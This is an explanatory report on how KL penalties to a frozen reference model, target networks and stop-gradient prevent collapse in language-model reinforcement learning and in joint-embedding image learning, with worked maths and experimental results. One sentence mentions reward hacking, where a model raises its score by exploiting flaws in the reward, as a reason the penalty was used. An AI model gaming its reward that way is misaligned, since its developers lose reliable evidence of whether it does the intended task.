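# KL penalties to a frozen reference model, compared with target networks and stop-gradient

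## Collapse, and the two kinds of training that keep an older copy of the model

Two common methods of training neural networks keep a second copy of the network alongside the one being trained. Reinforcement learning from feedback, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model, raises the probability of well-scored responses and often penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. In joint-embedding learning, which researchers use mostly on images, a network learns without labels to give matching representations to two views of the same picture, and the copy supplies the output that the network must match. This copy helps prevent collapse, a degenerate solution in which the network returns the same output for every input. Language model researchers also use the word "collapse", but for several different failures.

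### Two crops of one image

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called its representation, which other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that a good representation extracts the parts of the image that matter for later tasks. Joint-embedding learning assumes that whatever survives cropping, flipping and recolouring probably matters.

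Take one photograph of a dog. The program cuts out two random patches and resizes them, and it may also flip them or shift their colours. One view ends up showing mostly the head, the other mostly the back and some grass. SimSiam, the method that Chen and He (2020) introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, runs both views through the same encoder, which gives two vectors z₁ and z₂. A small extra network, the predictor, maps z₁ to a guess p₁ at z₂. The loss is the negative cosine similarity of the guess and its target,

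D(p₁, z₂) = − (p₁ · z₂) / (‖p₁‖ ‖z₂‖),

averaged with the same term for the views swapped. It equals −1 when the two vectors point the same way, and it cannot go lower.

Suppose the encoder ignores the image and always returns (1, 0), and the predictor passes its input through unchanged. Then p₁ and z₂ are both (1, 0), their cosine is 1, and the loss is −1, the lowest possible value, for every image in the dataset. An encoder that does register heads, backs and grass will usually have a slightly higher loss, because a dog's head does not fully determine what the other crop shows.

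Uelwer and colleagues use the term representation collapse for this outcome, in which the representations match across views but carry little or no information for anything else. It happened when Chen and He let the gradient flow through both sides of the comparison. The loss dropped to −1 almost at once, and a classifier on top of the representations did no better than chance.

Contrastive methods rule out the constant by also demanding that different images get different vectors. SimSiam makes no such demand, and neither does its predecessor BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) presented in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. SimSiam applies a stop-gradient to z₂: the update treats z₂ as a constant, although the same weights produced it. BYOL computes z₂ with a second network, the target network, whose weights ξ trail the trained weights θ as an exponential moving average (EMA):

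ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

The coefficient τ starts at 0.996, so each step at first closes 0.4 percent of the gap between the two networks. A constant output still reaches the lowest possible loss under both methods, but the target network and stop-gradient change the updates.

Grill and colleagues also tried using a randomly initialized network as the target and never updating it. This prevented collapse, but the trained network was trained only to match random features. A linear classifier on the resulting representations reached 18.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same test gave 1.4 percent for the random network itself and 74.3 percent for BYOL's main run.

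### Reward, and a penalty for moving away

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning treats that distribution as a policy, written π(y|x) for a response y to a prompt x. In a typical round of training, the program draws a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem, and samples several responses from the policy. A reward model, which is a separate network trained on human preferences between responses, then scores them. For mathematics and code, a checking program can do this instead. An update then raises the probability of the responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others.

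GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average score of the responses to the same prompt from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of those scores. If one response in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right response gets a weight of +1.73 in the update, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

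Nothing so far ties the policy to the model it started from. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward, and E is its average over prompts and the responses the policy samples. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, also call it the anchor. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for distance from π_ref.

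The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that only two answers are possible, A and B, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and that training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With natural logarithms,

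KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

If A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β is 0.5, this policy, which answers B one time in ten, scores 0.9 − 0.184 = 0.716. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.5. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693, and scores 1 − 0.347 = 0.653, which is less than the policy that sometimes answers B. With β at 0.1, always answering A scores higher, at 0.931 compared with 0.863.

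The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the policy and reference with the same numbers gives 0.511. The penalty uses the direction that averages over the policy's own answers, so it can be arbitrarily large if the policy often produces something the reference policy almost never would. If the policy drops an answer that the reference policy gave half the time, the penalty is only the 0.693 above.

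In practice, people estimate the KL divergence from samples instead of summing over all possible responses. Lambert describes the usual method in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training: sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and subtract the reference model's value from the policy's. In the example, each sampled A contributes +0.588 and each sampled B contributes −1.609, and the mean over many samples approaches 0.368.

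The purpose of the penalty has changed over the years. Zhang and Ba recount that it first kept training stable by limiting the size of policy changes. In training on human preferences, it then limited reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward), and in reasoning models it helps preserve the base model's abilities. Some developers have dropped it. Lambert reports that the team behind GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for terminal-using agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training breakdowns less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero.

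### Which copy is which

A single training run can keep several versions of the same language model, including more than one that is older than the policy being trained.

| Version | When its weights change | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, π_θ | At every update | The model in training |
| Sampling policy, π_old | At every new batch of responses, when it becomes a copy of the current policy | Writes the responses; clipping compares the current policy with it |
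| Reference policy, π_ref | Never, in the standard setup | The KL penalty measures distance from it |
| Label teacher, in some methods without outside labels | Slowly | Its answers stand in for correct ones |

The sampling policy, π_old, is needed because training programs generate responses in batches and may make several updates on each batch, so the model being trained soon differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO and its forerunner PPO (proximal policy optimization) compute the ratio π_θ/π_old for each token and clip it to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a well-scored response had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time, raising it above 0.12 during that batch doesn't improve the objective any further. But the next batch starts from the new value, and ten batches at that rate would take the token to about 0.62. Clipping therefore limits how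 fast the model changes, while the total distance from the starting model enters the objective only through the KL penalty.

The two are easy to confuse because they appear together in the GRPO objective and both keep the policy near an earlier version of itself. They can also fail separately. According to Lambert, the drift that troubles developers of tool-using agents in 2026 is mostly from the sampling policy. It comes partly from conversations of twenty or more turns, responses that span several updates, and small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not directly address those problems.

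### Three failures with one name

The constant vector in the dog example is a collapse of representations. Chen and He detected collapse by measuring how much each coordinate of the normalized output varies from image to image. The standard deviation is zero under collapse and about 1/√d when the vectors point evenly in all directions, where d is the number of coordinates. SimSiam's outputs have 2,048 coordinates, so the healthy value is about 0.022.

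A collapse of outputs, or loss of diversity, means that the model gives nearly the same response whenever it gets the same prompt. For example, a user who asks for a poem a hundred times gets nearly the same poem each time. Responses to different prompts still differ, and each may be good. In the worked example, the policy that always answers A has collapsed in this sense while earning the full reward. If A is right, the policy has lost only the other answer, which may or may not have been worth keeping.

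When a policy's answers collapse, it gives the same final answer to every problem, so the collapse shows only across prompts. An outside check would give such a policy a low reward, since one number cannot be the solution to most problems. But in label-free reinforcement learning the reward comes from the model itself, and a response may score 1 for agreeing with the majority answer among the samples. A policy that answers 0 to everything always agrees with its own majority and scores the maximum, for much the same reason that the encoder returning (1, 0) does. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy trained on majority agreement works out the correct total for a fraction problem, 142, and then states that the value is 0.

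Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. A policy can lose nearly all its diversity on every prompt and still solve each problem correctly, in which case measuring variety within prompts would detect the loss but measuring accuracy would not. Conversely, a policy that has settled on 0 can still word its reasoning in many different ways.

### Where the older copy comes from

Computing training targets with an older copy of the model goes back to Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Training pushes this estimate towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the best (slightly discounted) estimate for the next situation. The same network produces both the estimate and the target. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on learning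 to play Atari games, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that an update that raises Q in one situation often raises it in the next one too, which also raises the target, so learning may oscillate or diverge. They therefore cloned the network every C updates and computed targets from the clone, called the target network, until the next cloning. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) replaced the periodic cloning with a moving average, which made learning somewhat slower but more stable. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) show that under mild conditions, and with a well-tuned interval between copies, a target network can guarantee convergence in settings where training without one often diverges.

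Grill and colleagues say that target networks in deep reinforcement learning inspired the one in BYOL, although the risks differ somewhat. In Q-learning the value estimates may diverge, whereas in joint-embedding learning the model may collapse and give every input the same representation.

The frozen reference policy has a different origin. Lambert traces the KL penalty to work on dialogue agents in 2017, where it kept a fine-tuned model close to the one it came from. Researchers have only recently connected the two lines of work. Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference policy with a moving average of the policy and call the result "similar to a target network in deep Q-learning"; they mention BYOL as another success of the same technique. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also cite BYOL when they turn GRPO's reference policy into a slowly moving label teacher. Both papers treat the older copy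 as a way to make training updates better behaved. It certainly has that role in BYOL, which keeps only the trained encoder and discards the target network after training.

Lambert instead points out that maximizing the objective with the penalty amounts to moving the policy towards one particular distribution, the reference policy reweighted towards high-reward responses. The reference policy is therefore part of the definition of what training should produce, and replacing it with another model would change the ideal policy even for a perfect optimizer with no stability problems. It is hard to say the same of the target network in BYOL, because Grill and colleagues conjecture that BYOL's two sets of weights do not jointly descend any single loss.

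It is an open question whether a KL penalty to a frozen reference policy prevents collapse in a language model the way stop-gradient and target networks prevent it in an encoder, or whether it serves a different purpose that also requires a copy of the model. The answer matters to anyone who updates the reference policy during training, because doing so may remove whatever protection the frozen copy provided. It also matters to anyone who trains a model on its own majority vote and relies on the KL term to keep it from answering 0 to every question.

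## How stop-gradient and moving-average targets prevent collapse in joint-embedding learning

A constant output would minimize the loss in both BYOL and SimSiam, yet both usually learn useful representations. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) explains why this is puzzling for BYOL. As the target network and the trained network converge, the loss comes to measure only whether two views of an image agree, so the representations should collapse. In practice they don't, so the explanation has to lie in how the weights change during training.

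### One training step

A single step of BYOL runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of images and makes two randomly altered views of each, v and v′.
2. The online network, which is BYOL's name for the network in training, encodes v. A small network called the projector reduces the resulting 2,048 numbers to 256, and the predictor maps those to a guess.
3. The target network encodes and projects v′ with its own weights ξ. It has no predictor.
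4. The program scales both vectors to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine. It then swaps the views and adds the second distance to the first.
5. The optimizer changes the online weights θ, including the predictor's, to reduce this sum. It treats the target's output as a constant.
6. The target weights ξ move a little towards the online weights, by the moving average with coefficient τ.

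At τ = 0.996 the target is roughly an average of the online network over the last 250 steps. In the main run τ rises gradually to 1, so the target has almost stopped moving by the end.

SimSiam leaves out step 6 and the separate weights but keeps the blocked gradient. Each view is used once as the prediction and once as the target, so the encoder receives no gradient through z₂ in the first half of the loss but does receive one through p₂ in the second half. SimSiam therefore has the blocked gradient without the lag, whereas BYOL always has both.

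### The part of the gradient that stop-gradient removes

In SimSiam the weights θ affect the loss D(p, z) by two routes, through the prediction p and through the target z. By the chain rule,

dD/dθ = (∂D/∂p)(dp/dθ) + (∂D/∂z)(dz/dθ).

The first term changes the prediction to fit the target. The second changes the target to fit the prediction, and stop-gradient removes this term.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, studied a version of these methods in which every network is linear. In one dimension their model is small enough to work through by hand. An image is a number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance σ². The encoder multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Without normalization, the average loss is

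J = ½ E(p w x₁ − w x₂)² = ½ w² [(1 + σ²)(1 + p²) − 2p].

Collapse here means w = 0, which makes every output 0 and the loss 0 as well. The two parts of the gradient with respect to w are

- kept: w p [(1 + σ²) p − 1]
- removed by stop-gradient: w [(1 + σ²) − p].

With σ² = 0.25, w = 1 and p = 0.5, the kept part is −0.19 and the removed part is +0.75. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the kept part alone makes w larger, whereas the two together (+0.56) make it smaller. The full gradient shrinks w for any predictor, because the bracket in J equals (1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²), which is always positive. Tian and colleagues prove more generally that removing stop-gradient sends all the encoder's weights to zero, under a mild condition on the gradient's strength.

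With stop-gradient, a step of size 0.1 raises w from 1 to 1.019. If p stays at 0.5, this step increases the loss from 0.281 to 0.292. The predictor's own update raises p towards 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.8, where the part of the gradient that stop-gradient keeps is zero. Both w and p then stop changing, at a loss of 0.225w², although a smaller w would give a lower loss.

The loss is the same with or without stop-gradient, and w = 0 still minimizes it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that, in general, stop-gradient leaves the loss landscape unchanged but changes the updates, which no longer follow the direction of steepest descent. This protection is dynamics-based, meaning that the collapsed solution remains optimal but training tends not to reach it.

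### Removing one part at a time

SimSiam collapsed when Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and kept the architecture and all other settings the same. After 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) on ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 67.7 percent accuracy with stop-gradient and 0.1 percent without it.

Most other changes lowered accuracy without causing collapse. Removing batch normalization (a rescaling of activations across the batch) from the projector and predictor reduced it to 34.6 percent. Batch sizes from 64 to 4,096 all worked.

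The predictor is the exception. Without it, accuracy was again 0.1 percent even though stop-gradient was still in place, and the symmetric loss explains why. With no predictor the loss is

½ D(z₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(z₂, stopgrad(z₁)).

The first half of the loss pulls z₁ towards z₂, and the second half pulls z₂ towards z₁. Their gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of the ordinary loss D(z₁, z₂), so each half supplies the gradient that is blocked in the other. Similarly, in one dimension, setting p = 1 makes the kept part of the gradient wσ², which is positive for positive w, so gradient descent shrinks w.

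The predictor also has to be trained. When Chen and He fixed it at random values, the loss stayed high and accuracy was 1.5 percent, although the outputs did not collapse.

BYOL depends on the predictor just as much. Grill and colleagues got 72.5 percent accuracy after 300 epochs with both a predictor and a target network, 0.2 percent with only the target network, and 0.3 percent with only the predictor. They note that BYOL without its predictor closely resembles Mean Teacher, an earlier method that trains a network to agree with a moving average of itself while also learning from a few labels. Mean Teacher collapses without those labels. A slowly moving copy is therefore not enough by itself to prevent collapse, which also matters for label teachers in language models.

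### Targets that never move, move slowly, or copy at once

Grill and colleagues also varied the speed of the target. The accuracies below are averages over three runs of 300 epochs on ImageNet.

| Target network | Starting value of τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random network that never changes | 1 | 18.8% |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4% |
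| Copy of the online network at every step | 0 | 0.3% |

The last row is surprising because SimSiam uses essentially the same setup, a target that copies the online network at every step with the gradient blocked, and Chen and He reached 67.7 percent with it. The two groups used different optimizers, predictors and other settings. Grill and colleagues later found that BYOL could work without the target network if they raised the learning rate of the predictor alone, which gave 66.5 percent. Raising it for the projector too gave only about 25 percent.

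The moving average is one way to make the method work, and it isn't very sensitive to τ, since values from 0.9 to 0.999 all did well. Chen and He conclude that it may improve accuracy but doesn't directly prevent collapse. It also has a steadying effect unrelated to collapse. Adding a target network to SimCLR, a contrastive method whose loss already rules out a constant output, improved its accuracy by more than a point.

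A target that never moves is the closest counterpart of a frozen reference policy. Unlike the other entries in the table, it prevents collapse through the objective itself, which gives the collapsed solution a higher loss than others, so ordinary optimization does not favor it. In the one-dimensional model, if the target has a fixed weight a, a collapsed encoder (w = 0) has a loss of ½a²(1 + σ²), or 0.625a² for σ² = 0.25. The best encoder and predictor reduce the loss to 0.225a². A constant output is no longer optimal because the targets differ from image to image and the network cannot change them.

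With a frozen random target, BYOL learned a poor representation. The network could improve on the target, but the target never improved in turn, so the network had nothing better to learn from next. A reference policy is also frozen, but it is a pretrained model that already has most of the abilities its developers want to keep, whereas Grill and colleagues froze a network that had learned nothing. Their 18.8 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much freezing a good model would hurt performance.

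### Why the predictor is needed

Grill and colleagues offer an argument that assumes the predictor is always optimal. For each output of the online network, the predictor's best prediction is the average of the targets paired with that output. The loss is then the spread of the targets around this average, called the conditional variance. If the encoder stops distinguishing dogs from cats, the best prediction lies between the dog targets and the cat targets, and the spread cannot fall. The online network therefore cannot lower the loss by discarding information.

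A constant target would lower the loss because it has no spread, but the stop-gradient keeps the loss from pushing the target network toward a constant output. Instead, the moving average brings the target network closer to the online network, including any distinctions the online network has learned. Grill and colleagues conjecture that collapsed solutions are therefore unstable, and that the moving average helps mainly by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. The success of the faster-learning predictor fits this explanation.

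Tian and colleagues derive more detail from their linear model. Write s for the strength of one direction in the representation, which is w² in one dimension, and let the target's weights be k times the online weights. Leaving out weight decay, the equations are

dp/dt = α s [k − (1 + σ²) p]
ds/dt = 2 p s [k − (1 + σ²) p],

where α is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. A direction grows as long as p is positive and below k/(1 + σ²), and then stops. Noisier views (a larger σ²) lower this stopping point for the predictor, which is sensible, since a feature that changes between crops of the same photograph is less worth keeping.

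A real representation has many directions, which follow separate equations like these only once the predictor's main directions line up with the representation's. Tian and colleagues proved that this alignment happens under certain conditions and observed it when training an 18-layer network with BYOL on STL-10, a small image dataset with ten classes.

The moving average makes the conditions easier to meet. Early in training, the online weights grow quickly and the target lags behind, so k is small and the predictor only has to reach a low value. As growth slows, the target catches up, k rises towards 1, and the predictor has to reach a higher value. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

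They tested the idea on STL-10 with a linear predictor. When they forced its matrix to be symmetric, as the theory assumes, accuracy was 75.1 percent with the moving average and 36.6 percent without. With an unrestricted predictor, the moving average made little difference: accuracy was 74.5 percent with it and 72.9 percent without. This may partly explain why SimSiam works without a moving average.

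The theory also led to DirectPred, a method that sets the predictor without training it. DirectPred measures the variance of the predictor's input along each direction and multiplies that direction by roughly the square root of the variance. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, it reached 72.4 percent accuracy, compared with 69.9 percent for a trained linear predictor and 72.5 percent for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. This is good evidence for the theory because the method worked even though ImageNet training violates the theory's assumptions of linear networks and evenly spread data.

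### De-centering and de-correlation

Chen and He explained SimSiam differently, proposing that it implicitly alternates between assigning each image a vector, ideally the average representation of all its possible views, and training the encoder to match that vector. Since each training step uses only one other view of the image, they suggested that the predictor helps by learning to estimate the average.

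Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, object that the average would belong to the target, whereas SimSiam applies the predictor to the branch that receives the gradient. When they replaced the predictor with an explicit average over 10 or 25 views, the representations collapsed. The representations also collapsed with a predictor on both branches, and in a mirror-image SimSiam that blocks the gradient at the predictor's input instead of at the target. All of these runs scored 1 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for ordinary SimSiam.

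One explanation splits each normalized output into a center, the average output over the batch, and a residual, the remainder. If a batch contains two images with outputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the center is (0.8, 0) and the residuals are (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6). Under collapse, the residuals vanish and only the center is left.

In SimSiam, the gradient pulls a prediction towards the other view's encoder output, Z. If both branches have a predictor, the gradient pulls it towards the other view's prediction, P, and the model collapses. Whatever prevents collapse in SimSiam must therefore be in the difference, Z − P. Zhang and colleagues found that the center of this difference contains about −0.5 times the center of the predictions, so the difference pushes outputs away from their common average, an effect they call de-centering. In the mirror-image version of SimSiam, the corresponding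 figure is about +0.2, so the difference pushes outputs towards the average.

The residual of the difference has a second effect, de-correlation, which makes the coordinates of the representation less redundant. Zhang and colleagues trained SimSiam with each piece removed in turn:

| Part of the difference kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Center and residual | 66.6% |
| Residual only | 66.2% |
| Center only | 48.1% |
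| Neither | 1% (collapse) |

Either piece is enough to prevent collapse, but nearly all of the accuracy depends on the residual. An experiment with a predictor that can only add the same learned vector to every input confirms that de-centering alone prevents collapse. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this predictor reached 49.8 percent accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent for the usual predictor. The learned vector pointed almost exactly along the center, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

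Zhang and colleagues find the same two effects in contrastive learning, where they come from comparisons with other images. Other methods produce them by adding variance and covariance penalties to the loss. In SimSiam, they come from the predictor and the stop-gradient, and they disappear if either is missing.

### Examples that cannot all be fitted

The full gradient pulls representations together, but this can take time. Yao and colleagues trained networks to match images of digits and objects to class labels that were themselves learned vectors. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept dropping. As accuracy fell, the label vectors were drifting together.

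Yao and colleagues' minimal model has one vector vᵢ for each class i and one vector for each sample, and gradient descent moves these vectors directly, without a network. Most samples belong to one class, but a fraction r belong to every class. The researchers call these samples frustrated because no position can satisfy all their labels. The model also covers joint-embedding learning if each photograph counts as a class and its crops as samples. A crop that shows only grass resembles a frustrated sample because it could have come from many photographs.

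With no frustrated samples, each class settles at its own vector and nothing collapses. With any at all, the resting condition is

vᵢ = (1 − r) vᵢ + r v̄,

where v̄ is the average of the class vectors. The only solution is vᵢ = v̄ for every class. When classes are large, samples move to their class vectors at a rate γ and the classes merge at a rate of about γr. If 5 percent of samples are frustrated, the collapse is about twenty times slower than the fitting, which would explain why accuracy improves before it deteriorates.

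Yao and colleagues then add a linear predictor W, applied to whichever side receives the gradient, and a stop-gradient on the other side. The resting condition becomes

W² vᵢ = (1 − r) vᵢ + r v̄.

Averaging this over the classes gives W² v̄ = v̄, and subtracting that from the original gives

W² (vᵢ − v̄) = (1 − r)(vᵢ − v̄).

Classes can now stay apart if they differ only along directions that W² multiplies by 1 − r (0.95 in the example). They still merge along directions that W² leaves unchanged. Without stop-gradient, the predictor doesn't help keep classes apart. Separate classes would require a matrix built from W to have an eigenvalue of 1/(1 − r), which is more than 1, and Yao and colleagues prove that none of its eigenvalues can exceed 1.

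The simulations agree with the algebra. With stop-gradient, the classes typically stayed a stable distance apart, and the eigenvalues of W² gathered near 1 and 1 − r, with some near 0. Without it, the distances between classes quickly fell to zero. In a real network trained on handwritten digits, stop-gradient kept accuracy high for 200 epochs, and the loss levelled off well above that of the collapsing run.

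The digit result comes from one run. Yao and colleagues caution that rare collapses can still occur, especially during long training, because random differences between batches can push a healthy run into a collapsed state. Their equations leave out this randomness, as well as momentum and weight decay. The equations show that non-collapsed resting points exist only with stop-gradient, but they don't show that training will always stay near one.

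### Conditions for the protection to work

Every version of BYOL and SimSiam needs a blocked gradient to avoid collapse, and the standard versions also need a predictor. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (Lee and Lee, 2023) reports a variant that does not collapse even without a predictor. The method pairs each image with another from the batch and finds the two closest vectors, one from a view of each image. Those two receive the gradient, and each moves towards the other view of its own image, which tends to separate them. The method uses comparisons between images, as contrastive learning does, but only to decide where to block the gradient. With the predictor in place, it raised SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.9 to 69.4 percent and BYOL's from 69.9 to 71.1 percent.

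The predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, α, also matters. When Tian and colleagues replaced a linear predictor with the calculated optimum at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was 40.7 percent, compared with 74 to 75 percent for one trained by gradient descent, even though the argument from conditional variance suggests that the predictor can hardly be too good. Their equations suggest that a very fast predictor does the matching itself and leaves the encoder almost unchanged. Without weight decay, s − p²/α stays constant throughout training, so if p rises from near 0 to 0.8, s gains 0.64 when α is 1 but only 0.064 when α is 10. A slow predictor is risky too, because a direction is sure to escape collapse only if s starts above p²/α, and a small α raises that threshold.

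Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also has a workable range. It ties the encoder to the predictor, so that s approaches p²/α and the effect of the random starting values fades. On STL-10 this was worth about four points of accuracy, and in Grill and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, training without weight decay diverged. Yet it also pulls every direction towards zero. If η is its strength, p has to start above a threshold to escape, and once η exceeds k²/(4(1 + σ²)) no starting point is high enough. With σ² = 0.25 and a target that has caught up (k = 1), the model gives these values:

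| Weight decay, η | p must start above | p ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.683 |
| 0.25 | no value works | 0 (collapse) |

A lagging target makes this worse. With k = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the threshold doubles to 0.021, so a moving average that updates very slowly can let weak directions collapse while stronger ones remain.

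## What a KL penalty to a frozen reference does to the policy being trained

A KL penalty to a frozen reference policy changes which policy is optimal, whereas stop-gradient and target networks leave the collapsed solution optimal and change only the path that training takes. For any positive penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy could produce, and that probability can be calculated exactly with a short formula.

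### The optimal policy

Write r(y) for the reward of response y to a single prompt. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, take the logarithm of π\* and put it into the definition of the KL divergence of any policy π from π\*. This gives

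KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging,

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The left side is the penalized objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, so maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from π\*, which is zero only when π equals π\*. A real network may be unable to represent π\* exactly, in which case the optimum is the policy it can represent with the smallest divergence from π\*.

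Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The normalizing constant Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so the optimal policy's odds of A over B are exp(1/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient.

| β | Optimal odds of A over B | Optimal share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
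| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | practically 100% |

In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, the policy that answered A 90 percent of the time scored 0.716. The optimal policy answers A 88.1 percent of the time and scores only slightly higher, at 0.717.

The optimal policy depends on the reference probabilities as well as the rewards. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 1 percent, the optimal policy gives it 2.7 percent at β = 1 and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives A zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever A's reward.

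A policy that always answers A is never optimal. If q is the probability of A, the slope of the objective is 1 − β ln(q/(1 − q)), which falls without limit as q approaches 1, so moving a little probability back to B always raises the objective. The penalty in the objective therefore protects against a total collapse of outputs, but this protection can be very weak. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would never answer B in practice.

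### How the penalty changes the updates

The penalty can be folded into the reward. Each response then has a net reward of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and training raises the probability of responses whose net reward is above average. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the net rewards change as the policy moves:

| Policy's share of A | Net reward of A | Net reward of B |
|---|---|---|
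| 50% (start) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 73.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.61 |

The penalty has no effect on the first update because the policy and the reference policy are identical, whereas stop-gradient changes training from the first update. As A becomes more common, its net reward falls and B's rises. When A's probability reaches 73.1 percent, the two net rewards are equal and the expected update is zero. Above 73.1 percent, B has the higher net reward, so training pushes the policy back toward that point.

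This correction depends on sampling B. When the policy answers A 99.9 percent of the time, B has a net reward of 6.2, but fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight samples contain it. In every other group, all eight responses are A with the same net reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy whose outputs have nearly collapsed therefore recovers slowly, even though recovery would improve the objective.

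Changing β during training moves the optimum. Lambert recounts that the first work to train language models this way chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. At each update, the controller raised β by up to 2 percent if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 percent if the divergence was below. This made runs with different random seeds easier to compare, because they ended at about the same distance from the reference policy. Later recipes that keep the penalty mostly use a small fixed β.

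### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and π\* as the posterior, which is the reference policy updated on the assumption that its responses are good.

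One of their examples is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two replies, one with a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 0.3 chance. By Bayes' rule, an inoffensive reply is the first one with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. π\* gives the first reply the same probability at β = 1. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods are squared and the share rises to 90 percent, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. With β = 0.1, it is counted ten times and the share is 99.998 percent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

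Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to match it as closely as possible. At β = 1, the penalized objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that a reply drawn from the reference policy is inoffensive. In the example, that log-probability is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511. The objective for the untrained policy is −0.655, and the gap of 0.144 is the policy's KL divergence from the posterior. Korbak and colleagues' appendix uses β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any β.

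Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response or responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, which this report calls a collapse of outputs. They stress that even a perfect reward and perfect sampling would lead to the same optimum, so a faulty reward or poor exploration isn't the cause. They also cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

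Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method works because it matches a distribution rather than maximizing reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization alone degrades language models, while other methods that match a target distribution succeed without reinforcement learning. This argument is more convincing for open-ended writing than for mathematics, where a user may only want the right answer and some recent recipes succeed without any penalty. They partly anticipate this objection, replying that a full distribution still helps to measure the model's uncertainty and to choose between several sampled answers. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't help much in choosing β.

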